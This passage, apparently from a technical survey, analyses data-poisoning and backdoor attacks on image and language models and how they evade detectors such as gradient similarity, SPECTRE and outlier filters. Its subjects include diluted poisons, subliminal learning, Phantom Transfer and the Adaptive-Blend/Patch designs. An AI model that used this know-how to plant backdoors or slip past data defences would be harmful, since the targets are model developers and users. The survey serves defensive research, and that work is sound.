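The next table shows how often the attack changed the target's prediction before any defence.

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original experiments | 77.9% |
| Smaller attack, λ = 0 | 64.3% |
| Smaller attack, λ = 0.01 | 63.1% |
| Smaller attack, λ = 0.02 | 50.0% |
| Smaller attack, λ = 0.1 | 4.8% |

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the detector with λ = 0.01. They report that evasion reduced the attacker's success by 19%, but this compares 63.1% with the original 77.9%, so it includes the loss from running out of memory. Of the 14.8 points lost, 13.6 were already lost at λ = 0, when the attacker wasn't trying to evade anything. They attribute that loss to having fewer surrogates, because they found separately that using 40 poisons instead of 50 made no meaningful difference.

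Evasion itself lowered the attack's success rate by 1.2 percentage points. The published percentages are consistent with 84 attempts, 21 for each of four class pairs. If that is right, evasion reduced the number of successes from 54 to 53.

The higher values of λ show the conflict between strength and stealth. At 0.1 the attack almost never works. Hammoudeh and Lowd chose 0.01 because it was the largest value that did not reduce success significantly, and they report detection results only for that value. Detection results for 0.02 are also important, because half of the attacks still worked at that value, and an attacker who can try several targets might accept that rate if the poisons were much harder to find.

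### What evasion gained

With λ = 0.01, the average AUPRC of GAS fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The next table breaks this down by pair of classes. "Bird → dog" means the attacker wants the model to classify a bird as a dog.

| Classes | AUPRC without evasion | AUPRC with evasion | Attack success with evasion | Poisons deleted with evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird → dog | 0.77 | 0.65 | 76.2% | 36.0% |
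| Dog → bird | 0.66 | 0.56 | 57.1% | 21.6% |
| Frog → deer | 0.83 | 0.86 | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| Deer → frog | 0.67 | 0.66 | 81.0% | 85.0% |

Evasion made the poisons noticeably harder to find for two pairs and made almost no difference for a third. For frog → deer, detection improved slightly. The average fall of 0.05 is small compared with the variation between trials, which had standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.25.

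Shrinking the attack had a bigger effect than evasion did. GAS averaged about 0.90 on the original attack, but 0.73 on the smaller one before any evasion. Perhaps, with only four surrogates, the poisons surrounded the target less reliably in the victim's model and so aligned with the target less. That would make them both less effective and harder to detect.

When GAS used only the initial, pre-trained parameters, its average AUPRC was surprisingly higher with evasion (0.73) than without it (0.65), and slightly higher than that of the full GAS against the same poisons. The increase could be chance, because results varied by more than that between trials. Alternatively, the evasion may have mostly reduced alignment later in training, in which case a defender could compare scores from different stages.

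The target also became harder to find. FIT's average AUPRC fell from 0.86 to 0.78 with GAS and from 0.51 to 0.37 with GAS-L, so the choice between the two matters even more against an adaptive attacker.

Hammoudeh and Lowd translate the fall for GAS into a change in the target's average rank from 1.16 to 1.28, which makes the fall sound tiny. With only one target, the AUPRC in each trial is one divided by the target's rank, but one divided by the average AUPRC is not the average rank. For example, a target that came first in three trials and tenth in a fourth would have an average AUPRC of 0.775 and an average rank of 3.25. An average AUPRC of 0.78 could therefore include some trials in which the target ranked far from first.

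### Why most of the poisons stayed in the data

When the defender started from the true target, the deletion procedure stopped every attack on that target and removed at most 0.18% of the clean data for any pair. But for three of the four pairs, it left most of the poisons in place. For frog → deer, about 33 of the 40 poisons remained on average.

GAS may still have been able to find the remaining poisons, because the procedure stops as soon as the prediction on the target changes, which takes few deletions when the attack is fragile. GAS ranked the poisons best for frog → deer, the pair with the smallest share of poisons deleted and the lowest attack success rate. Across the four pairs, the share of poisons deleted rose with attack success.

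The remaining poisons are a risk if the defender retrains the model. Against the original attack, the procedure had deleted 36.0% of the poisons for frog → deer and 72.1% for bird → dog, roughly twice the shares it deleted here. A cautious defender could keep deleting highly ranked examples for a while after the prediction changes. This would probably delete little clean data when the ranking is good, but more when an attacker has made it worse.

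### Choosing images instead of altering them

Backdoor attackers often add a fixed trigger to ordinary pictures, which leaves no alteration to optimise, but they can still choose which pictures to use. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this with the photograph backdoor that makes a model classify cars as dogs. Their attacker ran the detector on a surrogate model and picked the 150 pictures with the lowest influence scores from 2,000 candidates. The attacker also knew the victim's random initial parameters, which the usual threat model doesn't allow.

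With randomly chosen pictures, GAS had an AUPRC of 0.997. This fell to 0.940 when the attacker chose the pictures with a surrogate that contained the backdoor, and to 0.925 with a clean surrogate. The attacker probably gained so little because every poison contains the same trigger, which accounts for most of the poison's alignment with the target. TracInCP's AUPRC fell from 0.61 to 0.36 with the clean surrogate but rose to 0.77 with the backdoored one, so an attacker who uses the wrong surrogate can make the poisons easier to find.

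The test used an easy case for the defender. In the main experiments, GAS had an AUPRC of at least 0.97 for every trigger on cars and dogs. Its AUPRC was as low as 0.74 when the attacker wanted the model to classify planes as birds, but Hammoudeh and Lowd did not try choosing pictures for that pair. They report how well the detector ranked the chosen pictures but not how often the backdoors worked, so we can't tell whether the small gain in stealth made the attack less effective.

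The people who built the defence ran both adaptive tests, using small photographs from CIFAR-10. The sentence attack, where GAS detected naive poisons almost perfectly, has no matching adaptive test. No independent group seems to have published an attack that optimises poisons against GAS, TracIn or influence functions, but this is based on a narrow search that may have missed work on poisons whose gradients imitate those of clean examples.

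### Using influence to make poisons stronger

Attackers have more often used influence estimates for the opposite purpose, to find poisons with a large effect. Designing the best possible poisons means solving one optimisation problem inside another, because the attacker has to know what model would result from training on each candidate set. Influence functions avoid most of the retraining this would take. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) used them this way, and Goldblum and colleagues describe a later attack that applied the same approach to recommender systems.

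*Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2025) uses influence to choose which pictures should carry a trigger, with the aim of making backdoors that still work when the trigger is very faint. On a set of photographs in ten classes, with 1% of them poisoned, halving the trigger's strength lowered the success rates of two earlier selection methods by more than 40%. Wei and colleagues found that these methods took very different numbers of pictures from different classes, so the backdoor worked on some classes and failed on others.

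Wei and colleagues' method estimates how much adding the trigger to each picture would lower the loss on other pictures that contain the trigger. It picks the pictures with the largest estimated effect, taking an equal number from each class. To save computation, it considers only pictures that are typical of their class, so it needs influence scores for less than 10% of the training set. They report that it outperformed earlier methods on four datasets.

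This attacker picks the pictures with the highest scores, whereas Hammoudeh and Lowd's picked those with the lowest. Wei and colleagues use "stealth" to mean few poisons and a trigger that is hard to see, neither of which necessarily hides a poison from a gradient-based detector. Choosing the most influential pictures may even make the poisons easier for such a detector to find. But stronger poisons also let the attacker use fewer, which can help the attack get past FIT.

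Infusion, a method from 2026, edits existing training documents instead of adding new ones. It uses an influence function to estimate how a small change to a document would shift the model's parameters and, in turn, the behaviour the attacker is targeting. It then searches for the edits with the largest predicted effect. On CIFAR-10, editing 100 of 45,000 images worked about as well as inserting a small number of explicit examples of the desired behaviour. Some edited datasets also affected a network with a different architecture from the one used to design them.

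The results on language were much weaker. Infusion tested a small transformer that solved simple ciphers and a small model trained on children's stories. The method could sometimes make a chosen output more likely, but the increase was rarely large enough to change what the model produced. Confident predictions were especially hard to change, and larger edits made the model incoherent. The method worked best at amplifying patterns that the model had already learned. It was also slow and required a lot of computation, even with an approximation of the Hessian designed for large models. These results fit the view in the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) that using influence functions to poison deep networks remains an open challenge because the networks' loss surfaces are not convex.

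A defender can compute the same influence estimates as an attacker, so estimates accurate enough to design a strong poison may also help the defender find it. The defender's task is still harder in one respect, because the attacker can compare a document before and after an edit, while the defender sees only the edited version and has to distinguish it from clean documents that may have more influence on the same output.

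## Poisons spread across many weak examples

Hammoudeh and Lowd's adaptive attacker tried to lower each poison's influence score while keeping the number of poisons small. An attacker who can add more data can instead use many more poisons, each with less influence. A detector that ranks examples individually doesn't measure the poisons' combined effect, so it can miss an attack spread across thousands of them.

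### The arithmetic of dilution

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a training set has 50,000 clean examples whose influence scores for some target follow a standard normal distribution. The poisons' scores have the same standard deviation but a higher mean. The attack works if these upward shifts add up to 300 across all the poisons. The defender deletes every example that scores above 4, including one or two clean ones.

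| | 60 strong poisons | 3,000 weak poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Shift per poison | 5 | 0.1 |
| Poisons expected above 4 | about 50 | about 0.14 |
| Share of the training set | 0.12% | 5.7% |
| Distance of the poisons' mean from 0 | 38.7 standard errors | 5.5 standard errors |

The threshold catches most of the strong poisons and usually none of the weak ones. Lowering it to 2 hardly helps, because the defender would then delete about 1,140 clean examples to remove 86 of the 3,000 poisons. FIT's test of the upper tail also fails, because the weak poisons raise the tenth-highest score by only about 0.02 from its clean value of 3.5, whereas the strong ones would raise it to about 6.

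If the weak poisons all come from one known source, the defender can still find them by averaging that source's scores. The average of 3,000 independent scores has a standard error of 1/√3,000, or about 0.018, so a mean of 0.1 is very unlikely to be chance. If the attacker splits a total shift of S evenly over m poisons, their mean lies S/√m standard errors from zero. Spreading the shift over more poisons therefore also weakens this test, but slowly. To bring the mean down to two standard errors from zero with the same total shift, the attacker would need 22,500 poisons, or 31% of the training set.

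Averaging only works if the defender knows which examples to average. The mean over the whole training set is 1.3 standard errors from zero. If the attacker puts 30 poisons in each of 100 sources, the mean for each source is about half a standard error from zero.

The scores' random variation must also be independent across examples, which is doubtful when the examples come from one source and share a topic or style. If every pair of the 3,000 scores had a correlation of 0.01, the standard error would rise from 0.018 to 0.10, and the poisons' mean would be only one standard error from zero. A clean source can also have a mean above zero because it is relevant to the target. Clean bird photographs, for example, should push a model towards "bird", so the defender needs to compare the source's mean with that of a clean batch of similar data.

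Gradients add up in much the same way. Suppose each poison's gradient has a cosine of only 0.02 with the target's, and the rest of each gradient points in a random direction perpendicular to the target's. The average of 3,000 such gradients of equal length has a cosine of about 0.74 with the target's, because the random parts mostly cancel and the shared part remains. With 60 poisons, the cosine would be about 0.15.

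Spreading an attack across many weak poisons evades GAS only if the attacker changes the direction of each poison's gradient. Shortening the gradient weakens the poison without lowering its cosine similarity. That may be why GAS still ranked Hammoudeh and Lowd's 1,000 half-strength poisons well, since they all contained the same trigger.

### The price of spreading

In the example, the attacker must control 50 times as many training examples, which may be impossible if the data come from a few trusted suppliers. On the open web, the attacker is limited by how much of their text survives collection and filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted in the comments of a web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching a language model's final training data. At that rate, 60 poisons would take about 46,000 attempts and 3,000 would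 take about 2.3 million.

A larger poisoned share may also make the model worse in general, which could alert the victim. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text with a controlled share of corruption. The models' ability to predict clean text fell roughly as a power of that share, though the exponent changed with model size and training time. The corruption was random, so poisons that resemble useful text might do less damage. Using more poisons does help the attacker against certified defences, which guarantee a prediction only up to a stated number of poisons.

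### When influences don't add up

The example assumes that the effects of the poisons add up. Influence functions rely on the same assumption, since their estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. This first-order approximation treats the effect of removing one example as independent of which others remain. It is accurate for small changes to the training data but can be inaccurate for large ones, such as removing thousands of related examples.

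Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested whether summing the influence estimates of individual examples predicts the effect of removing the whole group and retraining. They used logistic regression and its multi-class version on five datasets, including spam emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, most of them chosen so that their members had something in common. The summed estimates ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 (1 means identical order), but usually underestimated the size of the effect, often by a lot. Koh and colleagues also proved, with counterexamples, that the ordering need not be accurate in general.

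Near-duplicates show how a group's effect can exceed the sum. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derived an exact formula for linear regression. If a training set contains c identical copies of an example, then

effect of removing all c copies / effect of removing one = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

Here h is the leverage of one copy, which measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the model's prediction for that example depends on the example's label. With ten copies and h = 0.09, removing all ten has 91 times the effect of removing one.

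The correction depends on ch, the combined leverage of the copies. If ch is 0.3 and there are many copies, the group's effect is only about 1.4 times the sum of the individual effects. Poisons that differ from one another should interact even less, so the dilution example is probably a reasonable approximation for them. If the poisons are very similar, the attacker may need fewer of them than we would estimate by adding their individual effects, and their individual scores will understate the danger even more. Hu and colleagues also found the opposite effect, where removing two influential examples changes a prediction less than removing one of them.

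*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) tries to correct the estimates by recomputing the Hessian without each example before estimating that example's effect. This matters most when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more, because a single example can then change the Hessian noticeably. For groups of 0.1% to 5% of the data, the rescaled scores matched retraining much better than ordinary influence functions did, again with logistic regression. In a small poisoning test that added a mislabelled picture of a car or truck to the training set, ordinary influence functions tended to underestimate the effect of removing the picture, while the rescaled version came close.

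That test used one conspicuous poison, so we can learn little from it about thousands of weak ones. The rescaled scores are also still additive. For the ten copies above, they would predict that removing all ten has 10 times the effect of removing one, when the true figure is 91 times.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of examples in the group to the ordinary sum of influence estimates. The term is positive when two examples change the model in similar ways. A group of m examples has about m²/2 pairs, so for similar examples the correction grows much faster than the group. They compared the estimates with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network, using groups of very similar examples. On the harder combinations, the ordinary sum had almost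 no correlation with the true effects, and summed TracIn scores performed about the same. Adding the pairwise term raised the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67.

Ordinary influence functions did much worse in these results than in those of 2019, probably because the groups were more alike and some of the models were neural networks. An earlier correction, proposed in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019), improved the estimates for linear models, but Heo and colleagues found it unstable on other models.

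Even with better group estimates, the defender must still find the group. Scoring every possible set of 3,000 examples is infeasible, so the defender needs candidate groups, such as all the data from one website or contractor. Failing to find a group is also weak evidence that none exists. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) studies this error in statistics, where an approximation can miss a small set of data whose removal would change a conclusion. An analyst can check a set that the approximation identifies by deleting it and repeating the analysis, but this check can't reveal sets that the approximation missed.

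### A simple backdoor needs few poisons

Attackers don't always need thousands of poisons. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but it did not work with 100. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest and 0.00016% for the largest. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

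The number of poisons also mattered more than their share of the training data when a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and in tests that fine-tuned existing models. In one fine-tuning test, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. The model needed more poisons when each training batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

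A simple backdoor, then, works without spreading the effect across many examples, so the attacker would do that only to hide. A few hundred strong poisons that share a trigger should also be the easiest kind for gradient similarity to find, provided the defender has seen an input that triggered the backdoor and can use it as the target.

Detection gets harder as training sets grow. If the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be about 260 million clean documents. If the scores also behaved as in the dilution example, a threshold of 4 would catch about 210 of 250 poisons with a shift of 5, but it would also flag more than 8,000 clean documents. As the clean data grow, the defender therefore has to discard more clean text to remove a fixed number of poisons, unless those poisons stand out more.

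Souly and colleagues did not run any attribution method or test how many poisons the attack would need if each were designed to be weak. They also left open whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, though further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor in one of their tests. They did not try complex behaviours, such as an AI agent acting harmfully in particular circumstances, or changes in a model's general attitudes that need no trigger.

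### Subliminal learning

A language model can acquire a preference from training data that has no visible connection to that preference. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known example, a model came to favour an animal after training on lists of numbers produced by another model that favoured it. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model. How general the effect is remains disputed. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

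Reading the examples doesn't help here, since a list of numbers doesn't mention animals. Attribution might, because it measures an example's effect on the model, not its apparent subject. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and three animals for each. They scored the data with two versions of gradient cosine, computed at the final checkpoint, and with EK-FAC, an approximation of Koh and Liang's influence function that is practical for language models. They then trained new models on the data that each method scored highest or lowest and counted how often these models named the animal as their favourite.

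EK-FAC worked well in some cases. For one model with a preference for dogs, the 10% of tokens with the highest scores had as much effect as the whole dataset, and so did the top 30% of complete examples. The separation was much weaker for the same model with a preference for elephants. When EK-FAC scored complete examples, its results were indistinguishable from chance for three of the nine combinations of model and animal. Gradient cosines did worse, with no significant effect in more than a third of settings.

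Every method worked less well when it removed whole examples than when it removed single tokens. Weckbecker and colleagues suggest that a small share of tokens carries the effect and that these tokens are scattered over many examples. Each example's score was the average over its tokens, so ordinary tokens could dilute the scores of a few influential ones, even though nobody had designed the data to evade a detector.

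One baseline looks for the tokens on which models with different preferences would disagree. It was usually the best way to find the responsible tokens, but it requires access to those models and a good guess about what the attacker wants. In some settings, the tokens with the most negative EK-FAC scores, which should have worked against the preference, had about the same effect as those with the most positive scores. A defender who removed only the highest-scoring tokens would leave that part of the effect in place.

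*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) looked for the animal in the original model by comparing the model's average activations on 512 subliminal examples and 512 ordinary lists of numbers. The activations showed no sign of the animal. The gradients contained a weak signal. Adding it to the activations moderately shifted the model's preferences, but the signal was too weak to identify the animal, and the researchers say they would probably have missed it if they had not already known what to look for. Averaging over a suspicious group may therefore reveal little unless the defender also has the right target.

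### Phantom Transfer

The number sequences used in subliminal learning would look out of place in most training sets. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) produced a related effect with ordinary-looking questions and short answers. Models trained on these data came to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, even though filters had removed answers that openly referred to the favoured subject. The attack also worked when the model that wrote the data and the model trained on them came from different developers, which is unusual for subliminal learning.

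The researchers tested 11 defences that act on the data. One was a control that deleted 10% of examples at random. Two were versions of a word-frequency filter, and two were versions of a filter in which a language model judges each example. The stronger judge had a full description of the attack and its subject. Another defence paraphrased every answer, four looked for unusual examples in a representation space, and the last was a classifier trained on actual poisons. The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the attacker's subject as its favourite after four of these defences. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

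| Subject | Random deletion | Informed judge | Paraphrasing | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

No defence stopped the attack for all four subjects. Paraphrasing at least halved the rate for three of the four on this model, so Draganov and colleagues understate its effect when they describe the reductions from paraphrasing and the informed judge as marginal. However, paraphrasing did less on the larger GPT-4.1 and seemed to raise the rate for the United Kingdom.

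The word-frequency filters and the judges flagged less than 6% of the poisons, about as often as they flagged clean examples. But every training example in these tests was a poison, so even a filter that caught 90% of them would have left a smaller dataset that was entirely poisoned. Methods that look for outliers were also at a disadvantage because they had no clean majority to compare the poisons with. The researchers also made a version that used a trigger and had half clean data, and the informed judge and paraphrasing failed to stop that too.

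The share of poisons mattered more than their number, unlike in the 2025 backdoor experiments. A dataset with 2,000 poisons and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one with 4,000 poisons and 6,000 clean examples. A plausible explanation, from a commenter on the researchers' post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, is that training on clean data does little to undo a backdoor because the data rarely contain its trigger. A general change of attitude doesn't depend on a trigger, so every clean example can counteract it.

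If that is right, an attacker who wants a broad change needs to poison a large share of the data, no matter how strong each poison is. Weak poisons may help make up that share. Some of the poisons in Phantom Transfer had much less effect than others when used alone, but adding them to the stronger ones produced a more effective dataset than adding the same number of clean examples. The weak poisons may have had a small effect of their own, or they may only have taken the place of clean examples that would have counteracted the stronger poisons.

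None of the 11 defences used gradients or influence scores, so we can't tell from these results whether attribution would have found the poisons. A defender would first need a suspicious output to use as the target, and could get one by asking the model simple questions about its favourite things. When the researchers asked such questions, a language model judged that something was wrong with every model that had the untriggered preference, and with a clean model 30% of the time. The questions worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger.

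## Poisons that resemble clean data in representation space

Four of the defences that failed against Phantom Transfer looked for unusual examples in a representation space. Clean examples were not the majority in those tests. When they are, this approach often removes nearly every poison from an ordinary image backdoor, because the model tends to represent poisons and clean examples differently. An attacker who knows this can try to make their representations similar. The convex-polytope attack also depends on representations, but it uses them to change the label the model predicts for a target rather than to hide the poisons.

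### Two clusters in one class

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to pictures of cats, dogs and trucks and labels them all "bird". After training, the defender collects the activations that enter the network's final layer for every training picture labelled "bird". The real birds usually form one cluster and the triggered pictures form another. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this separation "latent separability" and report finding it in nine published backdoor attacks.

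They offer two explanations. To label a triggered cat "bird", the model has to override everything in the picture that looks like a cat, so it learns a very strong response to the trigger, and only the poisons produce that response. The model may also learn the backdoor as a separate shortcut, because nothing in the training data requires it to connect the trigger with what birds look like.

Several detectors rely on this separation. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, examines the representations one class at a time, and deletes the suspicious part of any class that seems to contain two groups. Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which a class's representations vary most and removes the examples furthest along it. Activation Clustering divides each class into groups and, in the version that Qi and colleagues tested, removes any group that makes up less than 35% of its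 class. SCAn tests whether two groups describe a class better than one. SPECTRE uses statistics that a minority of outliers can't easily distort to estimate what clean representations look like, then removes the examples that differ most from that estimate.

Unlike GAS, these detectors don't need a target, so a defender can run them before anyone notices a suspicious prediction. But they depend on how the model arranges its representations, which the attacker can influence through the training data.

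### Early attacks on outlier filters

Research on simpler models had already shown that a filter can depend heavily on attackers ignoring it. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) studied attacks that chose poisons to damage linear classifiers as much as possible. The attacks required only that each poison have valid feature values, so the poisons ended up far from the genuine data, and an outlier filter greatly reduced their effect. Poisons made by changing the labels of genuine examples did less damage to an unprotected classifier, but they were much harder to detect and so did more damage once the filter was in place.

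In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang optimised poisons under the constraint that they pass anomaly detectors. The same approach is difficult with a deep network's representations, because these depend on the training data, including the poisons. Some attackers avoid this problem by controlling the whole training process and adding a term to the training objective that penalises separation between poisoned and clean representations. An attacker who can only contribute data has to choose examples so that ordinary training brings the two groups together.

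### How Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch work

Qi and colleagues designed two attacks for this more limited attacker. Both change an ordinary backdoor in three ways.

Some of the pictures with a trigger keep their correct labels. Qi and colleagues call these "regularisation samples", and they call the triggered pictures that carry the attacker's label "payload samples". If the training data contain triggered cats labelled "cat" as well as triggered cats labelled "bird", the model can't fit them all by predicting "bird" whenever the trigger appears. It has to combine the trigger with other details of the picture. This should weaken the trigger's effect on the representation, so that the representation keeps more of the picture's ordinary content.

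The correctly labelled pictures also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses weaker triggers in the training data and the full trigger at test time. A test picture then contains a stronger trigger than any of the correctly labelled pictures, which can be enough to make the model predict the attacker's label.

The training triggers also vary from one image to the next. With a fixed trigger, all the payload poisons would share the same added feature. Varying the trigger should make their representations less likely to form a compact cluster.

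Adaptive-Blend modifies Blend, an existing attack that mixes a faint second image into the whole picture. The attacker divides that second image into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them to each poison. The attack uses equal numbers of correctly labelled pictures and payload poisons. Adaptive-Patch instead adds one of four small, faint patches to each poison, and the attacker uses two patches together at test time. This attack uses two correctly labelled pictures for every payload poison.

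### Results against the four detectors

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, 150 payload poisons (0.3% of the training set) and ResNet-20, a small image network. The next table gives averages over three runs for SPECTRE, the strongest of the four detectors against ordinary backdoors.

| Attack | Success before filtering | Payload poisons removed | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
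| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 0% | 94.8% |

Qi and colleagues gave SPECTRE advantages that a real defender might not have. They set it to remove 225 examples, 1.5 times the number of payload poisons. They also trained the model with and without data augmentation (random crops and flips of the pictures) and reported whichever result was better for the defender. About 145 of the 225 examples SPECTRE removed were poisons when the attack was Blend, but all 225 were clean when it was Adaptive-Patch.

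The other detectors also missed most of the poisons. Spectral Signatures removed 13.3% of the Adaptive-Blend poisons and 10.0% of the Adaptive-Patch poisons, somewhat more than SPECTRE did, while Activation Clustering and SCAn removed none. After filtering and retraining, Adaptive-Blend still worked 62% to 78% of the time and Adaptive-Patch at least 93%. Activation Clustering and SCAn also removed none of the ordinary Blend poisons, so their failure against Adaptive-Blend is weak evidence that its design helped it evade detection. SPECTRE provides the clearest comparison.

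Qi and colleagues also measured the separation directly with the silhouette score. For each example it is:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the example's average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the other group. A poison that is on average 4 units from other poisons and 5 from clean examples scores 0.2. A score near zero means that the groups overlap heavily. The average score was 0.26 for Blend and 0.47 for BadNets, an attack that adds a small fixed patch. It was only 0.11 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.09 for Adaptive-Patch.

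### Why the attack needs all its parts

Qi and colleagues removed parts of Adaptive-Blend to see which ones mattered, again using SPECTRE and 150 payload poisons.

| Version | Success before filtering | Payload poisons removed | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, varied triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Correctly labelled pictures only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Both | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

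With weak, varied triggers alone, about a third of the poisons remained after filtering, too few for the attack to work well. Correctly labelled pictures alone hid most of the poisons but made the backdoor unreliable even before filtering. Using both lowered the attack's success rate by 12.5 percentage points compared with ordinary Blend, but the attack kept most of its remaining success after filtering.

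Using more correctly labelled pictures hides the poisons better but weakens the attack. With 50, SPECTRE removed 45.3% of the payload poisons and cut the attack's success rate from 86.5% to 29.2%. With 200, SPECTRE removed none, but the attack succeeded only 74.1% of the time without a defence. With 450, the success rate without a defence was 56.5%, so adding more pictures after the poisons are hidden only weakens the attack.

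Two comparisons also suggest that the correctly labelled pictures are the main reason the payload poisons escape detection. SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the payload poisons from an attack that used Adaptive-Patch's four patches without such pictures. In another attack, which used several separate pixels as triggers, SPECTRE removed 64.0% of the payload poisons when there were no correctly labelled pictures and 10.0% when they were added. Adding them also raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 2.4% to 62.5%.

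SPECTRE removed most of ordinary Blend's poisons even when their number changed. Blend normally uses 150 altered pictures, while Adaptive-Blend uses 300. When Blend also used 300, SPECTRE removed 98.7% of the poisons. With only 50, it still removed 84.0%, and the attack's success rate fell from 69.7% to 8.7%.

### When the poisons become visible again

Adaptive-Blend works only within a limited range of poison numbers. It succeeded 18.1% of the time with 50 payload poisons and 58.2% with 100. As the number approached 1,000, both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect. Qi and colleagues think so many copies of the trigger pattern make the model learn a strong response to it despite the correctly labelled pictures. Spreading an attack over more examples can therefore make it easier to detect by clustering, unless each poison also becomes weaker or less like the others.

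The representations of poisons and clean data also still differ, though much less than in the ordinary attacks. Qi and colleagues measured this by training a linear classifier on the true labels, "poison" and "clean", to find the boundary that best separated the two groups. Part of the difference may be overfitting, because ResNet-20's representations have 64 dimensions and a boundary fitted to only 150 poisons can separate them slightly by chance. A detector also doesn't have the true labels, so it has to find the direction of the difference some other way.

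The choice of network matters too. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, ran SPECTRE on the same two attacks with ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, compared with ResNet-20's 270,000. On CIFAR-10 it caught 90.2% of the Adaptive-Blend poisons and 77.8% of the Adaptive-Patch poisons, and the attacks then succeeded less than 4% of the time. Plots of the representations showed much clearer clusters in the larger network. But SPECTRE also deleted 2.0% of the clean data in these tests, compared with about 0.5% in the original ones, so some of the improvement may come from deleting more samples.

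A larger network isn't a reliable solution. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, SPECTRE with ResNet-18 detected none of the poisons from either adaptive attack. In the original experiments, it also detected none on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 or MobileNet-V2, which both have larger representation spaces than ResNet-20.

The failures on GTSRB are weaker evidence for the adaptive design than they seem, because SPECTRE with ResNet-20 also missed every ordinary Blend poison there. A ten-class set of higher-resolution photographs provides a better replication, because SPECTRE removed all the ordinary Blend poisons from it but none of the Adaptive-Blend ones.

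Qi and colleagues designed these poisons to evade clustering, and some other kinds of defence still worked. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model, then trains the model to ignore it. It cut Adaptive-Patch's success rate to 2.2% but left Adaptive-Blend's at 72.4%. Another method fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and trains the original to imitate the copy. This reduced the success rate to 9.5% for Adaptive-Blend and 19.5% for Adaptive-Patch, but test accuracy fell from about 92% to 81%.

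Showing the full trigger at test time can also expose the attack. STRIP is a filter that blends other pictures into an input and flags the input if the model's prediction hardly changes. When Qi and colleagues set STRIP to flag 10% of clean inputs, it caught 99% of inputs with Adaptive-Patch's usual pair of patches. The attacker can choose a less conspicuous trigger, but the attack then works less often. STRIP caught 70% of inputs with one such trigger, which had an attack success rate of 86.5%, and 5.3% of inputs with another, which had a success rate of 25.6%.

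### Training a model to expose the poisons

Clustering detectors use a model that the defender has trained in the ordinary way, so the attacker can roughly predict the model's representations. The defender could instead train a model specifically to make poisons stand out. Qi and colleagues proposed one such method, confusion training.

The defender needs a small set of clean pictures, gives them random wrong labels that change at every step, and trains a model on them together with the suspect data. The clean pictures count heavily in the loss, so the model can't learn the ordinary connection between a picture's content and its label. But they don't contain the trigger, so the model can still learn to connect the trigger with the attacker's label. After several rounds, the defender flags the training examples whose labels the model still predicts correctly.

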